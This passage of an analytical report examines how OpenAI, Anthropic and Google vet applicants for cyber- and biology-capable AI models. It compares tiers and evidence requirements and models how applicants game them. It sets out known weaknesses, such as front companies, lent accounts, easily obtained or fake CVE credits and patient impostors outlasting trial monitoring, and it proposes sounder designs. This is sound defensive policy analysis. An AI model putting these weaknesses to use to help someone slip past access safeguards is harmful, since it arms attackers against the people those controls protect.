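- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams
- a recent credit for a flaw in the CVE catalogue
- a recognized testing accreditation, such as CREST

A smaller firm with none of these can still apply, but needs more paperwork. Its business registration must be at least a year old, it must have public information about its services, and at least two of its testers must hold certificates in offensive security. It also has to supply a client reference, a redacted statement of work, or a redacted test report from the past 12 months.

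A company's in-house team faces different requirements. It can show that the company takes security seriously with, for example, a recognized certificate or a program that has, for at least a year, paid outsiders who report flaws. The team must name its leader, give its approximate size, and provide certificates, published work or an internal test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A certificate is hard evidence, but the program has only the team's word that its tests are approved, even though approval is what separates a tester from an intruder.

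Anthropic tells applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It also says that "Matching a row doesn't guarantee approval", so a firm with all the right documents may still be rejected for reasons outside the list.

An earlier October version of the page gave reasons for rejection. Anthropic considered an organization's line of work, the risk of diversion, whether it could confirm who the organization was, and whether local law could compel the organization to hand over access. It was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The newer version added the evidence lists but dropped these reasons, so a testing firm can now find out what to send but has less idea what might count against it.

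A firm that doesn't get Red Team Access gets Defense Access if it qualifies, so it can tell roughly which standard it met. Anthropic doesn't promise to give reasons for its decisions. Refused applicants may reapply after seven days, and the company recommends doing so if something has changed or they have stronger evidence.

The top tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. An organization has to show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. It can enrol up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government", but it doesn't explain what officials check or whether they can veto an applicant. Members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier without a new approval for current models.

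Below the top tier, too, Anthropic mostly vets organizations and lets them choose the users. In the higher tiers, an organization may add only people from the team named in its application. On a Team plan, a subscription for small groups, every member of the organization gets Defense Access. Someone hired under another person's name, like Kurrle's accomplice, could therefore get access through an honest employer.

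Security firms need further approval for each service they sell to clients with Claude's help. Anthropic accepts services in which the firm's own staff operate the model and clients see only finished work. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a malicious user can do much less with a suggested patch than with direct access to the model, which they could try to steer towards an attack. Anthropic applies the same idea to Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code with Mythos and returns its findings. Business customers can use it but cannot prompt Mythos themselves, so some defenders may not need to apply at all.

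### Biology programs rely on contracts

OpenAI has a separate tier for organizations that want to use its general models in the life sciences. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organization. The research also has to be consistent with the institution's mission. Presumably, a children's hospital could easily show this for vaccine research but would have to explain why it wanted to study crop diseases.

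Most of the remaining requirements are contractual. The organization warrants that its answers are true, and a false answer is a material breach. It must report any change. It also warrants that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person who oversees access. If it suspects misuse or unauthorized access, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

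An organization must also indemnify OpenAI, meaning it pays the costs if a third party brings a claim because someone used the organization's access in violation of the terms. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund whenever it considers that necessary for safety or security. A warranty is still the applicant's own statement, like the H-1B employers' promise not to collude, but a university has more to lose from a false one than a company with no assets.

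OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life-science research. The application form, OpenAI's *Request access*, lists the principles the company uses as clear public benefit, strong governance and tight control over who gets in. The person applying must pass a government ID check. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research is for frontier biology and requires further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, so it seems to treat heavier vetting as a partial substitute for monitoring.

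OpenAI gave academic labs their own route in October, announced in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. The head of a lab at an American university, or someone the lab designates, applies for the lab. One lab's approval doesn't extend to others at the same university, and having a university email address doesn't help.

Anthropic's biology program is newer and less public. In August 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug-development questions. It was setting up a program with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. It promised more details later but didn't say who could apply or on what grounds. Approval through the Cyber Verification Program doesn't help biologists, because it changes only Anthropic's cyber safeguards.

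### Google's Fairwind

Google reserved a cybersecurity model for governments and trusted partners in July 2026 without publishing how it chose them, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Google launched a formal scheme, the Fairwind Program, on September 2. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026), Google's head of security and privacy, wrote that priority would go to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose technology millions of others depend on.

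Organizations apply to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* through the team that handles their Google Cloud account. Google says it runs background checks on their security history and "record of ethical operations", but it doesn't publish its criteria. Members may give access only to their own security teams and must track how employees use it. Google promises to respond to "eligible partners who meet our criteria", so other applicants may not hear back.

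### What each company discloses

The first table compares what applicants can find out before they apply. "Judgment" means a published standard that the company interprets case by case.

| Program | Published | Left to judgment | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak | Account requirements and broad factors | Risk, intended use, value to the ecosystem | Checks behind a result |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Security controls, evidence lists for Red Team Access | Whether a matching organization gets in | Weight of each factor, the US government's part in the top tier |
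| OpenAI biology tier | Requirements and contract terms | Whether the research fits the institution's mission | How OpenAI checks the answers |
| GPT-Rosalind | Principles and application steps | Public benefit, quality of governance | Weight of each principle |
| Anthropic life sciences (August 2026) | The program's existence and purpose | Unknown | Criteria |
| Google Fairwind | Priority groups and security terms | Record of ethical operations | Selection criteria |

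The second covers who can apply, what happens to those who fail and how many people are involved.

| Program | Who may apply | What a refused applicant gets | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak | Adults for Blue, organizations for both tiers | For individuals, a result without details | Expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Individuals for the lowest tier, organizations for all three | A decision, any lower tier they qualify for, and a chance to reapply after seven days | None found |
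| OpenAI biology tier | Organizations | No stated procedure | None found |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organizations and labs at US universities | A decision notice and the option of asking support staff | None found |
| Anthropic life sciences (August 2026) | Unknown | No stated procedure | "First participants" only |
| Google Fairwind | Organizations | No promised reply | More than 650 partners |

Google's figure of 650 partners and OpenAI's figure of thousands of users include only those the companies admitted or expected to admit. None of the three companies seems to have published how many applied, so a security firm that Anthropic turns down can't tell whether Anthropic accepts nearly all applicants or almost none.

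## Will AI access programs select for signalling skill?

Without admission figures, the programs' application requirements are the best guide to whom they admit. Spence's hiring model implies that a requirement sorts applicants only if impostors find it harder to meet than honest applicants do. It also helps if someone other than the applicant can check the answer.

| Requirement | Cost to an honest applicant | Cost to an impostor | Who can check it |
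|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description, such as an account of one's security work | An hour of writing | The same, or less with a chatbot | Almost nobody |
| Self-attested controls, such as background checks on staff | Little for a large firm, a lot for a small one that has to start them | Nothing, for someone willing to lie | The AI company for settings on its own platform, otherwise nobody |
| Identity documents | A few minutes and some privacy | Nothing under their real name, more under someone else's | The issuing government |
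| Third-party credentials, such as an accreditation | Nothing for those who already have them, months and money for others | Months and money, unless the issuer sells them | The issuer |
| Track record, such as published research | Nothing for people who work in public | Mostly time, though AI is reducing it | Anyone, if the record is public |

Self-description is the weakest of these, because a tester and an intruder can write the same paragraph. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, added a question to the project's form for reporting security flaws, asking whether the reporter had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, people answered truthfully for three or four reports and then stopped admitting AI use. Banning offenders did little, since they could come back the next day with a new account.

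Attestations have the same weakness, except where the AI company can enforce them. For example, an organization can't turn on Defense Access, the program's lowest tier, in Anthropic's developer console while its API keys (passwords that programs use) last longer than seven days. But Anthropic can't see whether a firm runs background checks. Someone who lies about their purpose will lie about that too, so the promise mainly burdens honest small firms.

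Identity documents make it harder to apply again after a refusal, and they give the police someone to look for. That should deter an attacker who lives within reach of the law, but it won't deter one whose own government is protecting them.

A public track record can be an excellent signal. Sebastian van de Meer, a German security researcher who has kept a technical blog since 2003, applied to Anthropic after its safeguards interrupted his work. According to van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the company asked in September for photo ID, a description of the work and evidence that anyone could check. His evidence included the blog, which took no extra work to submit, and an impostor could hardly produce 23 years of posts just to apply. But someone who has spent those years securing a bank under a confidentiality agreement has no public work to submit.

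### Credit for finding a flaw

A security-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access, Anthropic's middle tier, with a recent credit in the CVE catalogue of software flaws. This used to be a good signal because finding a flaw took skill and often weeks of work. Reporting it also led the developers to fix it, so an attacker had to give up something useful while a defender lost nothing. An attacker whose AI tools find dozens of flaws can report one and still have the rest to use.

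Finding flaws has become much easier. The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 in the catalogue for 2026 by mid-November, while Cisco Talos, a security research group, reported 48,196 for the whole of 2025. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that it is "easier than ever to find vulnerabilities". Van de Meer notes that Anthropic's public models will still search source code for flaws without any special approval. AI companies are therefore making it easier to produce evidence that at least one of them accepts.

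Some of the new reports are false. In July 2026, a newly created account on the code-hosting site GitHub published 55 of them, many about SQLite, a database engine built into many programs. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, found that 54 described flaws that did not exist. One blamed a function that SQLite's developers added only after releasing the version named in the report. The reports got CVE numbers anyway, and the software company Red Hat briefly gave one the maximum severity score of 10. Nobody in the process has to reproduce a flaw, and MITRE, the non-profit that issued the numbers, does little to verify who is requesting them.

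MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on the day Berger published the analysis, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026), so a fake credit may not last long. But SQLite is famous, and its users noticed the false reports. MITRE never contacted the developers, according to *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026), a forum thread that SQLite's creator began. A false report about an obscure project might therefore survive for months. It isn't clear what the account's owner wanted.

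In *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026), the maintainer of Little CMS, a software library for handling colour, complains about people who point an AI agent at popular projects and publish alarming reports "to collect GitHub credit". One of them got a CVE entry for a flaw that the maintainer had already fixed, apparently by copying the description of the fix. The maintainer then added a comment to some safe code falsely saying that it could overflow, and within days began receiving reports of a serious vulnerability there, with no steps to reproduce it.

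These are one maintainer's views of other people's motives, and the quality of reports has since improved in at least some places. curl ended its paid rewards in early 2026, after receiving seven reports in 16 hours, none of which identified a vulnerability, according to ITPro (2026). Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Ending the rewards may have driven off the worst reporters, but the tools had also got better.

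GitHub has seen a similar but larger surge. Private reports of flaws rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). Requests to GitHub for CVE numbers rose nearly tenfold in a year, and GitHub still granted 91–94% of them. Madison Ficorilli, who leads the Advisory Database team, described the first four months of 2026 as full of "AI slop", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Project maintainers may be rejecting the bad reports before anyone requests a CVE number, which would explain why the approval rate stayed high.

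The main problem for an access program is therefore that real credits have become easy to get. Suppose 1,000 testing firms apply, 50 of them impostors, and that before AI, 30% of the honest firms and 2% of the impostors would have had a recent credit. Requiring one would have admitted 285 honest firms and one impostor. If AI raises those shares to 60% and 30%, the same rule admits 570 honest firms and 15 impostors. The program benefits from turning away far fewer honest firms, but an honest firm is now only twice as likely as an impostor to pass, down from 15 times as likely.

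Getting a flaw published still takes longer than finding it. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations the company's strongest model, but only 126 had led to published CVE records. A credit that a project's own developers have confirmed is harder to get than one from MITRE's public form, so it remains better evidence of skill, though a capable attacker has that skill too.

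### Honest people without the right papers

A consultant who works alone testing clients' security is likely to be wrongly refused. A firm without a CVE credit, an accreditation or one of Anthropic's other accepted proofs must have at least two certified testers, so a one-person firm can't qualify that way, however good its owner is. The owner can't apply to the higher tiers as an individual either. New firms must wait until they have been registered for a year.

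Some forms of proof also test an applicant's patience with paperwork. A testing firm can qualify by being on the list of organizations that may issue CVE numbers. When users suggested that SQLite join that list to stop the fake reports, Hipp replied, "Yikes, that's a lot of process." SQLite is not a testing firm and doesn't need Anthropic's approval, but a small firm that reacted the same way would lose one way to qualify.

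Connections mattered a great deal at first. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). This favours companies with government-relations teams over volunteers who maintain important software and probably can't lobby for that long. Even the US government's cyber-defence agency, CISA, was missing from an early list of more than 40 organizations, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

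Where an applicant is based also matters. The 150 additional organizations Anthropic admitted in June came from just 15 countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Later that month, the US government cut off access to the newer Mythos 5, then let Anthropic restore it to a limited group that officials had approved, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). A legitimate hospital security team abroad could lose access for reasons unrelated to the team itself.

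Published complaints are a poor guide to how often this happens. The researcher who couldn't get into OpenAI's program had already got into Anthropic's, so unless the two companies were looking for different things, one of them probably made the wrong decision. Approval can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a site about application security, describes how Anthropic's safeguards blocked an applicant in the morning and the company approved them that afternoon. But applicants who write about security under their own names are easy to recognize as qualified, and they are also the most likely to publish an account of applying.

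### Impostors with the right papers

A front company with a registration, a plausible website and a written security policy could meet most of the lower tiers' requirements. An insider at an honest company gets access through the employer's good record. In the higher tiers, Anthropic limits access to the team named in the application, but this can't show which members might misuse the model.

OpenAI requires individuals to use physical security keys, which make accounts hard to steal but do not stop an owner from lending out the account, as the defense contractor did with his clearance. OpenAI forbids members to share or sell their access. Members are likely to be most tempted to do so with its specialized cyber models, which answer most of the advanced attack requests that its public models refuse.

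There seem to be no public reports of an approved user misusing this access. That is mildly reassuring, but the programs are less than a year old, the companies have little reason to publicize such a case, and misuse by an approved tester would look much like testing.

### Admission as a badge

Security companies have begun to advertise their admission to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. IRONSCALES announced that it was the first email security vendor verified under the program, and ArmorCode (2026) and Cycode also announced their admission. According to the analyst firm Futurum Group's *Ridge Security's Entry into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, the credibility that comes with admission is starting to influence which vendors customers choose. Cybercrime Magazine (2026) likened the program to a background check.

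In *Mondoo Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, Münch says anyone comparing vendors should treat admission as "a useful signal" because it gives an independent view of how a company operates. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* makes the same claim in nearly the same words, but denies that admission is "a marketing badge" and adds that approval doesn't prove one product is better than another. The two announcements are so similar that buyers can't learn much about either company from them.

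The review for the badge also seems to have been lighter than a background check. Van de Meer had to supply photo ID, a description of the work and some public evidence, and Secure.com says decisions took about two business days. Anthropic publishes no list of members, so customers can't easily check a company's claim to be one.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, a signal becomes less informative as applicants have more at stake. If admission to an AI access program also wins customers, firms that barely need the AI model have a reason to apply, and a dishonest firm gains a credential to show its victims. But a company that has advertised its approval would be embarrassed to lose it, which gives it a reason to behave well.

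### Is the worry overstated?

Most attackers may not bother to apply, because they can use open-weight models, which anyone can download. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models were six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the engineer techtipsy refused to apply to Anthropic for access and finished the work with an open-weight model, GLM 5.3. An attacker could do the same without showing a passport or leaving any record with an American company.

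Public models may also be better at this work than the restrictions suggest. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that the security company Aisle used smaller, cheaper public models to reproduce many of the results Anthropic had published for Mythos. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes a June letter in which a group of security leaders said that other American models and China's Kimi 2.7 could do what had caused alarm about another Anthropic model, Fable 5.

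But reproducing an already described flaw is easier than finding it, and six months is a long time when defenders are racing to repair software. Attackers willing to set up a front company to get the best model are probably well funded and patient, so even if the program attracts few attackers, those few may be unusually dangerous. As open-weight models catch up, attackers gain less from getting in, and defenders lose less by being refused. The experts Axios interviewed in June said companies don't need the most advanced models to defend themselves.

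AI-assisted discovery of software flaws has not led to a wave of attacks so far. Of the 1,061 published flaws that VulnCheck attributes to it, attackers are known to have exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. But that count includes only reported flaws, and attackers don't report the ones they find.

The companies also monitor members after approving them. Anthropic stores most members' data, has people review flags from its automated systems, and can withdraw access at any time. This monitoring should catch crude misuse, such as a request for ransomware, which stays blocked for everyone. It is less likely to catch an approved tester attacking a server without permission, because the request doesn't show whether the owner consented.

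Monitoring can also lead a program to rely again on how users describe themselves. According to an approval email from Anthropic on the company Fintable's website, members who think the safeguards have wrongly blocked something can send details for a team to review. This is fair to honest users, but it also gives persuasive impostors another chance to mislead reviewers.

### The prediction for each tier

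Public data do not show whether these programs admit the right people, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish refusal rates, the number of members they have removed or the amount of misuse they have found. The conclusions here are therefore predictions based on the programs' rules.

| Tier | What the decision seems to rest on | How much skill at applying should help | Likelier mistake |
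|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Identity, a security key, undisclosed checks | Little | Unexplained refusals |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Identity or registration, a description of the work | Some | Admitting impostors |
| Anthropic Red Team Access, accredited firms | The accreditation | Little | Insiders and lent accounts |
| Anthropic Red Team Access, other firms and in-house teams | CVE credits, references, reports | A lot | Both kinds |
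| OpenAI Daybreak Red and Google Fairwind | Mostly undisclosed | Unknown, though reputation probably helps | Refusing small organizations |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Detailed review with the US government | Little for writing, more for connections | Refusing outsiders |

Daybreak Blue asks applicants for hardly anything they could polish, so fluent writers have no advantage. An impostor with a genuine passport could gain access, but would get little help with advanced attacks.

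Defense Access asks for a description of the work, but its two-day target for decisions leaves little time to check it. The program probably admits most people who can prove their identity and describe their work plausibly. This is a weak check on applicants' purposes, but it favours good writers less than a competitive grant does, because the number of places isn't fixed. Wrongly admitting someone is riskier here than in Daybreak Blue, because even Anthropic's lowest tier includes the Mythos models.

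Skill at applying will probably matter most for firms and teams that seek Red Team Access without an accreditation. They write much of their evidence themselves or get it from people they choose, such as a redacted test report or a client's reference. A team that writes good reports and speaks at conferences will look better than an equally honest one that does neither, and a determined impostor could put together much of the same evidence. These reviews are already running late, and hurried reviewers are more likely to rely on how an application looks.

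In the top access tier, few organizations apply and reviewers look at each one closely, so a well-written application should matter little. Being known to the company or to US officials may help a lot, as it seems to have done when organizations lobbied for access to Mythos. Criminals can't easily become known in this way quickly, so favoring known applicants probably keeps out most impostors. But it may also make it harder for a foreign power-grid operator with nobody in Washington to vouch for it to get in than for an equally legitimate American one.

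## Which designs resist gaming?

An AI company can't see an applicant's purpose, but it decides what evidence to ask for, how much each piece counts, and how much access to give at first. Each decision can make gaming harder, but usually also disadvantages honest applicants somewhat.

### Publish the standard and hide the checks

A program can tell applicants exactly what qualifies and keep secret only how it looks for false evidence. Honest applicants then don't have to guess, so they avoid the near misses that kept creditworthy borrowers from getting loans in the Prosper simulation. An impostor who invents a client reference still doesn't know whether anyone will phone the client. Anthropic's evidence lists for Red Team Access come close to this design, and security clearance agencies have long used it.

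The secret checks matter most where faking is easy. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies tests whose inputs applicants can falsify with some difficulty. If falsification is effortless, a test gives the screener useful information only if the screener can detect the falsification. A program should therefore spend most of its checking time on what applicants write about themselves, which is easier to fake than a passport.

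This design doesn't stop people from acquiring genuine evidence just to qualify. A company has to drop items from its published list once they become easy to get, as credits for finding software flaws have. A secret check can also be wrong, and applicants who don't know about the mistake can't correct it.

### Give easily faked evidence less weight

In Frankel and Kartik's model, applicants game a signal more when the screener gives it more weight. Suppose gaming ability varies as much as the quality the screener wants, the two are unrelated, and the signal is moderately easy to manipulate (m = 1). If the screener gives the signal a weight of β, its average squared error is

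(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the loss from underusing the signal, and the second is the loss from gaming. The table gives the error for four ways of choosing β.

| How the screener chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 0 | 1 |
| Assumes nobody will game | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps adjusting until the weight fits the data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

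A screener who takes the signal at face value does as badly as one who ignores it. Most of the improvement comes from adjusting for the gaming, and committing in advance to a lower weight on the signal cuts the remaining error by only about 9%. Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can help far more when the best applicants are the worst at gaming. This may be true of access programs if impostors practise and engineers don't.

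The lower weight is hard to maintain. At 0.59, applicants game less and the signal becomes more reliable, so a reviewer looking at the new data would want to raise the weight to 0.74. Gaming would then return. Ball (2025), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, suggests preventing this by having an intermediary combine several pieces of evidence into one score. The intermediary gives some evidence less weight than it seems to deserve and other evidence more, so that the score is right on average. The person who decides sees only the score, so they can't undo the weighting. An access program could have one team score the evidence and another decide.

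This design has some experimental support. When participants in the Kenyan phone study knew the rules, the rules that relied less on easily changed habits had an average error 11% lower than the standard ones. However, those rules set payments on a sliding scale, as do the rules in both models, while an access program has only a few tiers. The design also disadvantages honest applicants whose best evidence is easy to fake, such as a newcomer whose only evidence is a clear account of her work.

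### Set the bar high and give people a reason not to fake

In the earlier example, scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and people above 50 were qualified. A bar at 60 separated them correctly because nobody would inflate their score by more than 10 points. Suppose faking becomes so easy that people will inflate their scores by up to 80 points. Even with the bar at 100, everyone above 20 can reach it, so 30% of all applicants are unqualified people who get in.

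Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the screener should keep the high bar but also approve some people who show a low score. Someone with a true score of 40 would spend three-quarters of what approval is worth to fake a score of 100, for a net gain of one quarter. A 25% chance of approval at 40 is therefore just enough to make faking pointless. Giving everyone below 50 a chance of approval equal to their gain from faking cuts wrongful approvals from 30% of applicants to less than 6%.

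Qualified people still have to inflate their scores to 100, which uses up, on average, almost a third of what approval is worth to them. The result also depends on Perez-Richet and Skreta's assumption that people who would do equally well by faking or being honest choose whichever is better for the screener.

No company will give attack tools to one in four suspected impostors. But offering a lower tier can have a similar effect, because applicants who can get useful access by truthfully describing a modest need gain less from exaggerating. Anthropic already gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their application. This should reduce exaggeration by people who would be content with Defense Access, but not by attackers who need the higher tier.

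### Ask someone other than the applicant

Third-party evidence works best when the program contacts the third party directly and when that party sometimes turns people down, unlike those who sell awards to EB-1A visa applicants. An AI company could ask each accreditation body how many applicants it rejects, and stop accepting accreditation from bodies that reject almost nobody.

Most of the third-party evidence Anthropic accepts shows that a firm exists or has skilled staff. The best evidence of an acceptable purpose would come from the owner of the systems the firm wants to test. If Anthropic finds the owner's contact details independently and asks the owner to confirm the job, an impostor would need a cooperating owner or a convincing fake one. The check takes staff time, and some clients don't want anyone to know they are having their security tested. It also doesn't help a new firm that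 has no clients yet.

### Have someone vouch for the applicant

arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, used to rely on third-party evidence for most newcomers. An email address from a university or research institute was usually enough. Since 21 January 2026, newcomers have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to the science reporter Jones (2026). The astronomer Ralph Wijers told Jones that the change was a response to a rising tide of fraudulent submissions.

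Mathematics on arXiv had switched six weeks earlier. The *Math Endorsement* page still offers automatic endorsement to newcomers who have an institutional address and can claim an earlier paper that a co-author submitted.

*The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (Wang, 2026) used the records of three million papers to compare the number of first-time submitters before and after the change. The number fell by about 13%, with the drop concentrated in fields where researchers have few co-authors. In subjects such as economics and quantitative biology, nearly half of the expected newcomers did not appear. Physics, where some experiments have hundreds of authors, was largely unaffected.

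A comparison with bioRxiv, a similar site for biology, suggests that people posted elsewhere instead of giving up research. Wang counted newcomers but did not assess the quality of their papers, so some of the missing papers may have been junk. But unless economists write far more junk than physicists, the rule partly screens for connections.

Newcomers without connections have to ask strangers for arXiv endorsements. In *Seeking arXiv cs.AI endorsement*, a Hugging Face forum post, an author published an endorsement code and invited any qualified reader to use it. The first reply came from someone who said the decision wasn't theirs.

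The researcher Monperrus gets more endorsement requests than before because of generative AI, and requires people to pass three checks before endorsing them. The first is a verified LinkedIn profile, so the endorser relies on another company's identity check. An independent researcher's *Open Letter*, published in April 2026, reports that arXiv refused to make an exception after the researcher disclosed a disability. The researcher had suggested that arXiv let people without an endorser submit provisionally and review their submissions itself. That is one person's account, but any vouching system needs a route for people nobody knows.

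Vouching is more informative if the sponsor loses something when the applicant misbehaves. arXiv can suspend a person's ability to endorse, which costs most researchers very little. Suppose vouching is worth 1 to a sponsor, in goodwill or future business, and costs L if the program later catches the applicant misusing access. If the chance of that is q, the sponsor gains from vouching only when

q × L < 1

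Say q is 50% for an impostor and 1% for an honest applicant, because of false alarms. Any penalty between 2 and 100 then makes a sponsor willing to vouch for honest applicants but not for impostors. If an impostor offers a bribe worth 10, the penalty has to be more than 22. But if monitoring catches only one impostor in 20, the penalty has to be more than 220 to outweigh the bribe, and sponsors stop vouching for honest applicants once it reaches 100. Shared liability therefore needs both good monitoring and sponsors who can tell impostors from honest applicants.

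OpenAI's biology program already makes institutions liable for third-party claims over misuse of their access. That suits a university, which can discipline its staff, but an independent researcher may have no institution to accept that liability for her.

### Start small, then watch

Companies that make DNA to order judge the customer and the order together. According to *CRC-Screen* (2026), each order includes details about the customer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare the requested sequence with lists of known pathogens and toxins, send flagged orders to a human reviewer, and sometimes ask the customer for a further attestation. Because every new order must pass the sequence check, approval of a customer's earlier harmless orders doesn't extend to later ones.

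*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that synthesis is a natural checkpoint because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. But AI can design sequences that work like the listed ones without resembling them, which makes the sequence check less reliable. This makes knowing the customer more important, and the customer's own attestation adds little to that knowledge.

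An AI access program can also decide repeatedly, starting users with limited access and widening it as they build a record. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose tiers with stricter registration, more logging and greater power to revoke access for more capable models. They have not tested the scheme.

Suppose a program admits 950 legitimate users and 50 impostors to its lowest tier. Each month, monitoring catches 20% of the remaining impostors and wrongly suspends 1% of the legitimate users. After six months, about 13 impostors and 894 legitimate users remain, so the impostors' share has fallen from 5% to 1.4%. Monitoring has also wrongly suspended 56 legitimate users. But if half the impostors follow the rules until they reach a higher tier, about 32 remain and their share is 3.4%. A patient attacker can get through a trial period by waiting, like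 the spies who spent years working towards a job with access to secrets.

Monitoring works better on ordinary users than on expert ones. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models while people use them. Fifteen already have commercial versions, but these methods hold up only against users of low or medium skill, and only if the company running the model cooperates.

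Limiting what a user can reach may work better than trying to recognize bad intentions. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends that approved researchers bring their code to a secure environment that holds the dangerous data, and take out only results that have passed a risk check. An AI company could let new users run a cyber model in a closed workspace that can't connect to anyone else's computers. This would be less convenient, and people who work on live systems would need broader access.

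### Link repeat applications

A program that ties every application to a verified person or organization can also limit how often each one applies. Anthropic's seven-day wait and two-day reviews would allow a refused Defense Access applicant about 40 attempts a year. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the applicant would have a more than 98% chance of being accepted within a year. The real chance would be much lower if reviewers took earlier refusals into account, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they do.

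A program could make people wait longer after each refusal, for example a week, then a month, then six months. That allows four attempts in the first year, which at the same 10% chance per attempt gives an applicant a 34% chance of getting in. Applicants with new evidence could skip the wait. Otherwise the rule would be hard on someone like the OpenAI applicant who suspected that an early application on the wrong form had caused the refusals.

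arXiv has combined a limit of this kind with a way back in. It bans authors for a year if they submit papers that they plainly haven't read, for example with a chatbot's comments left in the text. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. The rule catches careless authors, but The Next Web points out that it will miss fluent papers with invented data.

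### Draw lots

AI companies have less reason than research funders to reject qualified applicants at random, since they can usually serve one more customer, but their reviewers' time is limited. Anthropic, whose Red Team Access reviews are running late, could check applicants' basic documents first and then randomize the order of full reviews, so that nobody could get reviewed sooner by lobbying. A hospital in the middle of an attack would need a faster route, and people would then try to qualify for that route.

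Economists disagree about whether randomness helps in general. Frankel and Kartik cite work arguing that it can improve yes-or-no decisions and save applicants effort. An applicant just below a sharp cutoff gains a lot from a little faking, and randomness reduces that gain. Ball proves that random weights can't beat fixed ones in a model where the evidence adds up to a score.

A program could also closely investigate a random sample of members. If it investigates one in ten and always detects an impostor it investigates, deterring an impostor requires that the loss from being caught be more than nine times the value of access. An established company might lose that much in reputation, but an attacker using a throwaway identity wouldn't. If the program investigates half the members, the loss only has to exceed the value of access, but the work is five times as great.

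### Give reasons and hear appeals

The security researcher whom OpenAI refused couldn't tell whether the problem was identity or eligibility. A program could tell applicants which part of their legitimacy they failed to establish, such as identity or eligibility, without revealing which check they failed. American lenders already have to give refused applicants specific reasons.

Appeals are worthwhile because most refused applicants are probably legitimate. The legitimacy screen in the earlier example refused 190 legitimate applicants and 40 impostors, so 83% of those refused should have been admitted. Suppose all 230 appeal, and a second reviewer who considers only new hard evidence accepts half of the legitimate applicants and 5% of the impostors. The program gains 95 legitimate users and two impostors, and the impostors' share of those admitted rises only from 1.3% to 1.4%.

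The restriction to hard evidence matters because an appeal that is a chance to write a better letter again rewards skill at applying. Impostors can also use the stated reasons to see which part of their story to improve, so an organized group may learn more from its refusals than an honest individual does. arXiv requires a section chair to confirm each one-year ban and lets authors appeal, according to The Next Web. This safeguard takes little staff time while bans are rare, but a program that refuses hundreds of people a week would need more staff.

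### Let applicants choose between paperwork and monitoring

Third-party evidence and monitoring burden different applicants. A newcomer may have no accreditation, clients or sponsor, but often doesn't mind if the company sees her work. An established testing firm has plenty of documents, but its contracts may forbid it to show anyone a client's weaknesses. Requiring both evidence and monitoring from everyone would shut out many honest applicants in each group.

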